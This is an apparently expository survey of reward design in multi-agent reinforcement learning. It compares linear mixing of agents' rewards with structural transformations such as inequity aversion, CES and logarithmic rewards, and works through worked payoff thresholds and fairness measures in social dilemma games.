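# Linear reward mixing and structural reward transformation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

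## Social dilemmas and rewards that take others into account

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Each agent observes something of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went for it. When the agents' interests conflict and each pursues only its own reward, the outcome is often bad for all of them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making each agent's reward also depend on how the others fare. One way is to add a fixed share of the others' rewards to the agent's own. Another is to change the form of the reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty whenever one agent earns more than another.

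### Learning in a shared environment

The usual formal model is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted. In many versions an agent sees only part of the state. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, for example, gave each agent a view of 15 × 15 cells on a larger grid. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions: for every observation, it sets a probability for each action. The rewards an agent collects over one run of the game, called an episode, add up to its return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, usually with later rewards counting for less:

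$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t\right]$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

Most agents in this literature are independent learners. Each has its own policy and trains on its own observations and reward, and no central controller optimises the group's total reward. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. An experiment therefore tests a reward and a learning process together, and agents may fail to learn to cooperate even when the reward makes cooperation the best policy.

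### Greed and fear

The simplest conflict of interest has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Four letters name the payoffs to one player: R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, S for cooperating with a defector, and P for mutual defection. A Prisoner's Dilemma that MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, use as an illustration has these values:

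| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 8 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 12 | P = 4 |

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, list the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating alone (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed, T − R, is the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Fear, P − S, is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Both equal 4 in the table. A Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

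A sequential social dilemma takes place over many steps, so "cooperate" stands for a whole policy instead of a single move. Hughes and colleagues extend the definition to any number of agents by comparing the average earnings of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators. There is fear if defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed if they earn more when many do. Nobody can work out such policies by hand in a game with thousands of states, so Hughes and colleagues trained them in environments altered to force agents to cooperate or defect. In one game, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to do the shared work, and gave the others a small group reward to get them to do it. The resulting payoff curves had the shape of a social dilemma.

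### Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room

Cleanup is one of three games that recur in the experiments. It is a public goods game, in which someone must give up some reward to provide something everyone shares. The agents, usually five, move around a grid with an orchard and a river, and each earns 1 for every apple it collects. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level no apples grow at all. Hughes and colleagues start each episode above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. Agents that stay in the orchard earn more than agents that clean, but if all of them stay, none earns anything.

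Harvest is a commons game that requires restraint. Each apple again earns a reward of 1, but how fast apples grow back depends on how many uneaten apples remain nearby. In the version used by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot never regrows an apple if there are no apples within two cells. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.5% with one apple in range, 2% with two, and 5% with three or more. An agent that takes the last apples in a patch gains a few points immediately but destroys the patch for everyone until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Later papers vary the layout and group size.

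Both games also give agents a beam for fining one another. Each hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. The target loses as much reward as fifty apples provide, so returns in these games can be far below zero.

Escape Room is much smaller. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* as a game for N agents with a door that opens only while M of them pull a lever. An agent at the open door earns 10, and an agent at the lever loses 1. In the original version, an agent also loses 1 whenever it changes position. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a version in which every agent chooses at each step to stay put, pull the lever or go to the door, and M is half the group, rounded up. With five agents, the best possible total is 17, with two agents earning 10 each and three losing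 1 each. Selfish learners end with 0, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents. Even the best episode is unequal, so the agents can share the loss only by taking turns at the lever over many episodes. In Cleanup, by contrast, a cleaner can walk back to the orchard and eat within the same episode.

### Given and effective payoffs

The idea of changing an agent's payoffs to describe its concern for others is older than reinforcement learning. It comes from interdependence theory, a social psychology framework that Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in the 1970s. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) explain its terms for relationships between partners. The given situation is each person's immediate, self-centred interest. A transformation turns this into the effective situation, which is the set of preferences a person acts on after considering wider matters, such as long-term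 goals or the partner's well-being.

Games have the same distinction between given payoffs, which the environment provides, and effective payoffs, which the agent acts on. MacCoun and Polcz show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If each player values an outcome by the sum of both payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 16 to each player, mutual defection is worth 8, and the two outcomes where only one player cooperates are worth 12. Cooperating then has the higher effective payoff whatever the other player does (16 against 12, or 12 against 8), so the dilemma disappears even though the given payoffs are unchanged.

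MacCoun and Polcz call this rule MaxJoint and list it with several others. MaxOther counts only the other's outcome, MaxRel counts one's own outcome minus the other's, and MinDiff counts only the size of the gap between them. All of these except MinDiff are weighted sums. A weighted sum is therefore one kind of outcome transformation, and calling a reward a "transformation" does not specify which kind it is. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), which brought the scheme into deep reinforcement learning, used a transformation that is not a weighted sum.

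### Linear mixing and structural transformation

Linear mixing, as the term is used here, replaces an agent's reward with a weighted sum of its own reward and the others':

$$\tilde r_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r_{-i}$$

$\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. The weight on others, $w$, runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless) and does not depend on what happens in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $w = 1/2$ gives effective payoffs of 8, 6, 6 and 4, half the payoffs under MaxJoint. How large $w$ must be to remove a dilemma depends on the sizes of greed and fear.

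Papers write the same reward in several ways. One's own reward plus $\alpha$ times the others' average is linear mixing with $w = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, multiplied by a constant. Social value orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how a person trades their own outcomes against others', is expressed as an angle $\phi$. If a paper defines the reward as $\cos\phi$ times one's own reward plus $\sin\phi$ times the others', the weight is $w = \sin\phi/(\sin\phi+\cos\phi)$, so 45° corresponds to one half. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but it can affect training, so Mohamed and colleagues ran a control that increased an agent's own reward without using any information about the others.

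Group size matters when comparing weights across papers. With five agents, $w = 1/2$ means that an agent's own reward counts four times as much as each other agent's. All five rewards count equally when $w = 0.8$.

Structural transformation is not a settled term in the literature. Here it means any change to an agent's reward that no fixed-weight sum of the agents' rewards can reproduce. Inequity aversion is the clearest case. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it to Markov games. For two agents it reads:

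$$u_i = r_i - \alpha\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \beta\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The first penalty applies when the agent earns less than the other, and the second when it earns more. Under linear mixing, one extra point for the other agent always changes $\tilde r_i$ by $+w$. Under inequity aversion, the same point changes $\tilde r_i$ by $+\beta$ if agent $i$ is well ahead and by $-\alpha$ if it is behind, so a weighted sum with a single fixed weight cannot reproduce both effects.

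As long as the agent stays ahead, however, the formula reduces to $(1-\beta)\,r_i + \beta\,r_j$, which is linear mixing with $w = \beta$. The two models therefore differ for that agent only if it can reach outcomes that put it behind.

In games with many steps, agents rarely receive rewards at the same moment. An agent that has just eaten an apple is "ahead" for one step, but this means very little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards fade. A fixed-weight sum of these totals is still a fixed-weight sum of rewards, spread over time, so smoothing alone does not make a reward structural. A reward becomes structural when its weights depend on history. Mohamed and colleagues tried such a rule, which keeps a ledger across episodes and discounts an agent's gains if that agent has been ahead.

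Another structural form has linear mixing as a special case. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) reward, a formula from economics:

$$u_i = \left((1-w)\,r_i^{\rho} + w\,r_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the plain weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, until at $\rho \to -\infty$ only the smaller one counts. Take rewards of 12 and 4 with $w = 1/2$. The result is 8 at $\rho = 1$, 6 at $\rho = -1$, and 4 in the limit. (Wei and colleagues describe $\rho = 0$ as the setting that ignores inequity, but by their own formula that setting is $\rho = 1$.)

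Papers differ in how they distinguish linear from structural rewards. Wei and colleagues call their whole CES reward "reward sharing" and separate altruism (the weight) from fairness ($\rho$). McKee and colleagues also use "reward sharing" for their SVO agents, whose reward includes a penalty for deviating from a target ratio between own and others' rewards. If the target is equal rewards, an extra apple for another agent reduces the penalty when that agent was behind and increases it when that agent was ahead, so the reward is structural. Demir and colleagues accordingly class SVO with inequity aversion as "fairness-based", whereas Mohamed and colleagues write SVO as a weighted sum. Because the same name can refer to either kind of reward, readers need the formula to tell which kind a paper tested.

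Other agents' outcomes can also affect an agent's learning through more than its reward. Mohamed and colleagues compare changing the reward with changing the size of each policy update without changing the reward. Other work links the agents' internal states.

### Measuring what a group achieves

All the usual measures use the original payoffs, regardless of the reward the agents trained on. Otherwise, a group's score could improve merely because its reward formula had changed.

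Collective return is the sum of all agents' environment rewards over an episode. (Hughes and colleagues also divide it by the number of steps, so figures from different papers may be on different scales.) Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With $R_i$ for the return of agent $i$ and $N$ agents:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the returns. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtract 1 afterwards, so that a single zero return lowers the result without making it zero. In Escape Room, where some returns are negative, they first add 5 to every return. The lowest return is that of the worst-off agent.

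Three invented groups of five agents, each with a collective return of 1,500, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Returns | Equality | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 each | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
| 375 for four, 0 for one | 0.8 | about 114 | 0 |
| 1,500 for one, 0 for four | 0.2 | about 3 | 0 |

Equality is fairly high in the second group, even though one agent has nothing. It also becomes unreliable when fines push the total towards zero, because the total is in its denominator. Nash welfare and the lowest return are much more sensitive to the excluded agent.

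Measured equality also depends on the period over which a paper averages returns. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing their measures, so a group whose agents take turns at the lever counts as equal, while a group in which the same three agents always operate it does not. The two groups would look identical within a single episode.

Changing the reward can affect any of these measures by changing which policies earn the highest return, or by making a good policy easier to find. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion does both, since the penalty comes soon after the selfish act while the damage to the group comes much later. An improvement from a structural reward therefore doesn't prove that the structure was necessary, because a weighted sum with a well-chosen $w$ might have produced the same improvement. Which of the observed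 effects can a weighted sum reproduce?

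## When each kind of reward makes cooperation worthwhile

In a one-shot two-player game, an agent's effective payoffs determine its best reply to a cooperator and to a defector. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it does best to defect against both. In Chicken, it does best to defect only against a cooperator, and in a Stag Hunt, only against a defector. If cooperating is the best reply to both, cooperation is dominant and the game is no longer a social dilemma. Linear mixing and structural rewards move a game between these cases in different ways. The worked examples below use invented payoffs, not experimental results.

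### Thresholds for linear mixing

When both agents make the same choice they earn the same payoff, and mixing two equal numbers changes nothing. Mutual cooperation is still worth R and mutual defection P. Only the unequal outcomes change. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns T while the other earns S, which is worth $(1-w)T + wS$, or $T - w(T-S)$. A lone cooperator gets $S + w(T-S)$. Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator when

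$$R \ge T - w(T-S), \quad\text{that is,}\quad w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-S},$$

and to a defector when

$$S + w(T-S) \ge P, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w \ge \frac{P-S}{T-S}.$$

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, derive both thresholds. The thresholds are greed and fear, each divided by the difference between the two agents' payoffs when one exploits the other.

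Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is 2, fear is 1 and the gap is 5, so the thresholds are 0.4 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector:

| w | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Chicken |
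| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |

Between 0.2 and 0.4 each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so one cooperates and the other defects. The payoffs don't determine which. (There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. Each then cooperates with probability 5w − 1, which climbs from 0 at w = 0.2 to 1 at w = 0.4.)

This game passes through Chicken because greed exceeds fear. When fear exceeds greed, the best reply to a cooperator switches to cooperation at a lower w than the best reply to a defector, and the game passes through a Stag Hunt. For example, if T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then greed is 1, fear is 2 and the gap is 4, so the thresholds are 0.25 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector. At w = 0.4, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting 2.4, while cooperating with a defector is worth 1.6 and defecting 2. A lone cooperator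 gives up 2 points so that the other can gain 2, which is only worthwhile for an agent that values the other's points at least as highly as its own. If greed and fear are equal, as in MacCoun and Polcz's example, the thresholds coincide and the game goes straight from a Prisoner's Dilemma to dominant cooperation.

Linear mixing yields a Stag Hunt only when fear exceeds greed. In the first game, no weight can be both at least 0.4 and below 0.2, as a Stag Hunt would require, so an agent with a single fixed weight cannot be a conditional cooperator there.

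The possibility of conditional cooperation also affects whether concern for others survives selection. Salahshour and Couzin simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own weight. The agents knew each other's weights, played the equilibrium of their effective game, and reproduced according to their given payoffs. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation evolved only when R was above 4, where fear exceeds greed. Conditional cooperators withheld cooperation from selfish agents, which lowered the selfish agents' payoffs. When R was below 4, defectors had the highest payoffs and took over. A designer who fixes the weight by hand avoids this problem, but a weight that removes the dilemma may not last if given payoffs decide which agents survive.

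### Converting between conventions

Published thresholds use different parameters for the weight on the other player's reward. If a player's reward is written as own + k × other, then k = w/(1 − w), which is also the tangent of the SVO angle. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses this form, in which the thresholds become (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The total includes the player's own payoff, so for two players w = a/(1 + 2a).

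| w | k (own + k × other) | SVO angle φ | a (own + a × total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 14° | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 18° | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 34° | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 45° | no finite value |

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as (1 − α) × own + α × total. The total includes the agent's own reward, so the expression simplifies to own + α × other. The paper's α is therefore k, though it is easy to mistake for the linear mixing weight w. For example, α = 0.5 means w = 1/3.

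Papers also set different standards for success. Apt and Schäfer look for the smallest fraction at which the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) require cooperation to be dominant. In the game with T = 4, the first standard needs w = 0.25 and the second needs more than 0.5. (Willis and colleagues would not count that game as a social dilemma at all, because a lone cooperator adds nothing to the total.)

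### More than two agents

In larger groups, the threshold depends on how the benefits of cooperation spread. Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a share 1 − w of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The agents actually transfer rewards, but the resulting payoffs are the same as under linear mixing. In their two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns 1 by defecting or gives the other 3 by cooperating, and the threshold is w = 0.25.

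They extend this game to three players in two ways. In one version a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the others, and in the other it gives all 3 to one neighbour. Cooperation needs w = 0.4 in both versions, because the average reward of the others rises by 1.5 either way. If the agent can weight each of the others' rewards differently, the second version needs a total weight of only 0.25, all of it on the neighbour the agent can help. The reward is still a fixed-weight sum, so lowering the required weight this way doesn't take a structural transformation.

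Apt and Schäfer give formulas for any number of players, which can be converted by arithmetic to thresholds on w. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs c and gives b to every other player, the threshold is c/(b + c) regardless of group size. In their public goods game, contributions are multiplied by m and split equally among all n players, and the threshold is 1 − m/n. With m = 2, it is 0.6 for five players and 0.96 for fifty, so a weight that works in a small group can be far too low in a large one.

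Apt and Schäfer find that no finite fraction of the total is enough in some games, including the Tragedy of the Commons and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. At the level of use that is best for the group, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total but still benefits the taker, so an agent that values its own points even a little more than other agents' points will take too much. Harvest agents also choose how much to take, so thresholds from games with two actions may understate the weight that Harvest needs for the best possible collective return.

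### Inequity aversion

Hashidate writes Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion as two weighted sums. An agent that is ahead follows linear mixing with w = β, its aversion to being ahead. An agent that is behind acts on $(1+\alpha)\,r_i - \alpha\,r_j$, where α is its aversion to being behind, so the other's reward has a negative weight. Equal outcomes again keep their values. An agent that exploits a cooperator is ahead and gets $T - \beta(T-S)$, so it prefers to cooperate when $\beta \ge (T-R)/(T-S)$, which is the linear-mixing threshold with β in place of w. A lone cooperator is behind and gets $S - \alpha(T-S)$. This is at most S, which is below P in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so no degree of inequity aversion makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector.

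In the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, setting the aversion to being ahead (β) to 0.4 or more therefore produces a Stag Hunt, which linear mixing cannot produce from those payoffs. With β = 0.5 and no aversion to being behind (α = 0), the effective payoffs match those for w = 0.5, except that cooperating with a defector is worth 0 instead of 2.5. The agent then cooperates only if it thinks the other agent will cooperate with probability at least two thirds. Raising α to 1 lowers the payoff of a lone cooperator to −5 and raises the required probability to 92%. Aversion to being behind leaves both equilibria in place here but makes the cooperative one riskier.

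Inequity aversion can also create a new dilemma. In a game of Chicken with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a selfish agent yields to a defector because 1 is better than 0. Once α exceeds 1/3, yielding is worth less than 0, so the agent defects instead. If β is below 1/3, it also defects against cooperators, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Linear mixing never does this, because a larger w only makes cooperating more attractive.

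Both models have the same thresholds against a cooperator, so data on how people or agents respond to greed cannot distinguish them. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who ran one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with T = 7, P = 2, S = 1 and four values of R. As R rose from 3 to 6, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 60%. The threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.17 under both models, so the result fits either. Replies to a defector are more informative because the models' thresholds differ there.

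### CES rewards

The CES reward changes the weighting gradually, with the smaller of the two rewards counting for more as ρ falls below 1. Equal outcomes again keep their values at every ρ. With equal weights (w = 1/2), exploiting and being exploited are worth the same to an agent. In the game with T = 5 and S = 0, that value is $\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = 5 \times 2^{-1/\rho}$. It is 2.5 at ρ = 1 and 1.25 at ρ = 0.5. Both are less than R = 3 and more than P = 1, so cooperation is dominant. The value falls to 1 at ρ ≈ 0.43, and for any lower ρ the agent prefers to defect against a defector, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

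This Stag Hunt is much easier to solve than the one inequity aversion produced. At ρ = 0.4, a 5% chance that the other player cooperates is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Even when ρ falls to zero, the required chance is only 25%, because exploiting a cooperator is then worth nothing, just as being exploited is.

At lower weights, reducing ρ doesn't always help. With w = 0.3, the first game is Chicken at ρ = 1. As ρ falls, the game turns back into a Prisoner's Dilemma at about 0.75 and then becomes a Stag Hunt at about 0.70, because a little concern for equality removes the agent's willingness to cooperate with a defector before it removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator.

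CES thresholds also depend on the zero point of the payoffs. Adding 1 to all four payoffs moves the CES threshold from 0.43 to about −0.52, so a constant bonus can determine whether CES agents face a Stag Hunt. The same bonus makes no difference under a weighted sum. It leaves greed, fear and the gap unchanged, so the thresholds of linear mixing and inequity aversion stay the same. Willis and colleagues note that their measure is also unaffected by adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive one.

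### Logarithmic rewards

Xu and colleagues replace each payoff with its logarithm before adding:

$$u_i = \log r_i + k \log r_j$$

The idea comes from proportional fairness, which engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunications networks. Maximising a sum of logarithms also maximises the product of the payoffs, so the rule favours the same outcomes as Nash welfare when k = 1.

Their theorem gives the smallest k at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth $(1+k)\log R$ and defecting is worth $\log T + k\log S$, so the agent cooperates when

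$$k \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

If T is no larger than R, as in a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the threshold is zero. The formula is Hashidate's threshold for a weighted sum, with each payoff replaced by its logarithm. The theorem covers only the reply to a cooperator. By the same calculation, cooperating is a best reply to a defector when $k \ge (\log P - \log S)/(\log T - \log P)$.

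Taking logarithms can change which kind of game lies between the thresholds. Adding 1 to the payoffs of the first game gives T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Under linear mixing, the thresholds stay at 0.4 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector, with Chicken in between. With logarithmic rewards, the thresholds for w are about 0.23 against a cooperator and 0.39 against a defector, with a Stag Hunt in between. The game changes because logarithms shrink differences between high payoffs more than differences between low ones. Greed, the difference between T and R, falls from 2 to 0.41, while fear, the difference between P and S, falls only from 1 to 0.69.

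The theorem holds only for strictly positive payoffs, since zero has no logarithm, and a payoff close to zero can largely determine the result. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.01, the thresholds for w are 0.08 and 0.74, and the wide range of weights between these values gives a Stag Hunt. Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff before taking logarithms, which would reduce that payoff to zero and leave its logarithm undefined, but their proof omits the subtraction.

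They also require TS ≤ R², so that the threshold for k does not exceed 1, and remark that standard payoffs meet this condition. It holds in every social dilemma with positive payoffs, because 2R > T + S and the geometric mean of T and S is never larger than their average.

The logarithmic reward is a weighted sum of log-transformed rewards. It still counts as structural under the definition used here, because the value of an extra point for the other agent depends on how much that agent already has. It ranks outcomes the same way the CES reward does as ρ approaches zero.

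For games with many steps, Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each agent's expected return, not of each separate reward. The resulting policy update divides each agent's contribution by that agent's expected return, so the learner follows a weighted sum whose weights change as the returns do. With k = 0.5, a point for the other agent counts 2.5 times as much as a point for the learner when the learner's expected return is 100 and the other's is 20. It counts one tenth as much when the returns are swapped. With linear mixing and k = 0.5, it would count half as much in both cases.

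Inequity aversion and CES rewards with ρ below 1 both give the other agent's points more weight when the learner is ahead than when it is behind. The learner is ahead when it exploits a cooperator and behind when it cooperates with a defector, so these rewards can discourage it from exploiting cooperators without making it willing to support defectors. Linear mixing has to use the same weight in both situations.

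### When agents are uncertain about each other

A Stag Hunt leaves an agent's choice dependent on what it expects. Hashidate analyses this with agents that know their own weight but not the other's. Each agent assigns a probability q to the other cooperating, and it cooperates if its own weight is high enough. Rewritten in terms of w, the cutoff is

$$w \ge \frac{q\,(T-R) + (1-q)(P-S)}{T-S},$$

an average of the two thresholds. If greed exceeds fear, an agent that expects more cooperation needs a higher weight to cooperate itself, and there is only one symmetric equilibrium. If fear exceeds greed, it needs a lower weight, and several equilibria can exist with the same payoffs and the same spread of weights. (A separate proposition in the paper has even selfish players cooperating when fear exceeds greed, which the payoffs rule out. The cutoff rule doesn't depend on it.)

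Hashidate's example is the game with T = 4 with 2 subtracted from each payoff, which doesn't change the incentives. When agents' values of k are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the game has one equilibrium where everyone cooperates and another where nobody does. The second is fragile. By his formulas, if agents expect 1% of the others to cooperate, about 1.5% will want to cooperate, and repeating this step leads to full cooperation.

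He concludes that his results carry over to inequity aversion, but he again tests a case where fear exceeds greed. In the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two rewards lead to very different outcomes. If w varies evenly between 0 and 1 across a large group of agents with linear mixing, the cutoff is (1 + q)/5, and in equilibrium two thirds of the agents cooperate. If instead β varies evenly between 0 and 1 and α = 0, the cutoff is (1 + q)/(5q), and in the only equilibrium nobody cooperates. Even if all agents expected universal cooperation, only 60% would cooperate. If they expected 60%, only 47% would, and so on down to zero. Inequity aversion can therefore sustain cooperation between two agents who have enough of it but fail in a group where some have little.

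Mixed groups can also create problems for altruists. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) models a Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of altruistic and selfish agents. The selfish agents always defect. The altruists can settle at the point where the group's welfare is lowest, because cooperating and defecting are equally good for them there. In the paper's example, performance drops by 20%. With random pairing, it follows from the payoffs that such a low point lies between full defection and full cooperation only if T + S < 2P, meaning that a lone cooperator loses more than the other agent gains. The first game does not meet that condition, since T + S is 5 and 2P is 2.

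### What one-shot thresholds leave out

In Cleanup and Harvest, greed and fear vary with the number of cooperators and with the state of the river or the orchard, so a weight that makes cleaning worthwhile in one situation may be too low in another.

Willis and colleagues point out that repeating a game for a known, finite number of rounds leaves the threshold unchanged. In the last round, agents have no later rounds to consider, so they play it as a one-shot game. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Infinite repetition adds infinitely many equilibria, including some in which selfish agents cooperate. Suppose two selfish agents play the first game indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.5. With w = 0.1, far below either threshold for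 dominant cooperation, the required factor falls to 0.43. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore not, on its own, evidence of concern for others. Nor does conditional cooperation prove that an agent's reward is structural, because the agent may just be reciprocating.

The thresholds also don't account for the learning process. In a Stag Hunt, early experience can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If both mostly defect at first, each finds that cooperating lowers its reward, and neither gets much chance to discover mutual cooperation. Mixing in others' rewards can help even though mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium. Wei and colleagues cite a proof by Peysakhovich and Lerer that this mixing raises the probability of reaching the better equilibrium in Stag Hunt games.

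Finally, the one-shot theory omits credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Linear mixing makes this harder as w grows. With five agents and w = 0.8, every apple adds 0.2 to every agent's reward, no matter who ate it. Most of an agent's reward then comes from events that it did not cause and may not have seen. Wei and colleagues note that agents with a partial view can get confusing reward signals from teammates' unobserved behaviour. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that agents trained on the group's total reward learn poorly because an agent's reward need not correlate with anything it does. In the one-shot theory, raising w beyond both thresholds never makes cooperation less attractive, but in training, a weight high enough to make cooperation the best policy may also make that policy harder to learn.

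## How each kind of reward divides work and gains

Even when cooperation is worthwhile, the agents who do the work may not be the ones who gain. Linear mixing and structural rewards can both make a group cooperate but divide the work and gains very differently. The payoffs below are again invented unless a source is named.

### Splitting a fixed total

Suppose two agents can end up with 10 points and 0, or with 5 each. Under linear mixing with w = 1/2, both outcomes are worth 5 to both agents, so neither agent prefers one over the other. A CES agent with equal weights also values the even split at 5, but it values the uneven split at only 2.5 when ρ = 0.5 and at about 0.3 when ρ = 0.2.

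No weight makes 5 points each strictly the best division for an agent that mixes rewards linearly. If w is below 1/2, each point the agent takes from the other raises its mixed reward by 1 − 2w, so it does best by taking all 10. If w is above 1/2, it does best by giving the other agent all 10. At exactly 1/2, every division gives it the same mixed reward.

Structural rewards don't all favour equal shares either. An inequity-averse agent that is ahead follows linear mixing with w = β, so with β below 1/2 it also wants everything. With β above 1/2, it gives away just enough to make the shares equal. A CES agent with ρ below 1 wants the ratio of its own share to the other's to be

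$$\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

An agent with w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5 would keep 8.4 of the 10 points. Wei and colleagues chose w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2 for Cleanup, and an agent with those values would keep only 2.6. Neither of two such agents would regard equal shares as ideal, so if they end up with equal returns, it is because each is generous to the other.

Favoring equality can also greatly reduce the total reward. A CES agent with equal weights and ρ = 0.5 prefers 2.6 points each to a split of 10 and 0, although this nearly halves the total. At ρ = 0.2, it would prefer even 0.4 each to that split.

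The same comparison gives a prediction about work. Suppose one agent can clean the river for a whole episode while the other eats 10 apples. Alternatively, both can do some of each job, but they lose time walking between the river and the orchard and eat only 4.5 apples each. Linear mixers with w = 1/2 value the fixed roles at 5 and the shared work at 4.5, so they specialise. If sharing the work produced 6 apples each, they would share it. CES agents with ρ = 0.5 would share in both cases, because the fixed roles are worth only 2.5 to them. Linear mixing therefore allows fixed roles and favours them when specialising pays, whereas an inequality-sensitive reward favours sharing both the work and the apples. (Wei and colleagues report this contrast in two-agent Cleanup.)

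CES agents and inequity-averse agents would both rather share, but that preference may not be enough to bring sharing about. Suppose each agent can only clean all day or eat all day, and both get nothing if the cleaner stops. A CES cleaner values its position at 2.5, which is better than 0, so it keeps cleaning for a free rider. An inequity-averse cleaner values the same position at −10α, so it stops.

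### Efficient outcomes that a weighted sum can miss

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome gives one agent more without giving another less. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, argue that agents trained on mixed rewards cannot find some efficient outcomes. They cite work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues on single agents with several objectives. In the multi-agent case, each agent's return corresponds to one objective.

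A Prisoner's Dilemma from the same paper helps to show the problem. It has T = 15, R = 10, P = 5 and S = 0, and one player has a third action, Sacrifice, which gives the other player 21 and the sacrificing player 0, whatever the other does. Under linear mixing, players cooperate only if w is at least 1/3. Sacrificing becomes better than cooperating when 21w exceeds 10, at w ≈ 0.48. Between these weights, both players cooperate, so a designer can avoid the sacrifice by choosing a moderate weight.

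If the 21 becomes 31, sacrificing beats cooperating at any w above 0.32, and defecting beats cooperating at any w below 1/3. So no weight leads to mutual cooperation, even though no other outcome is at least as good for both players. A CES agent with equal weights and ρ = 0.5 still cooperates with a cooperator, because it values mutual cooperation at 10, sacrifice at 7.75 and exploitation at 3.75.

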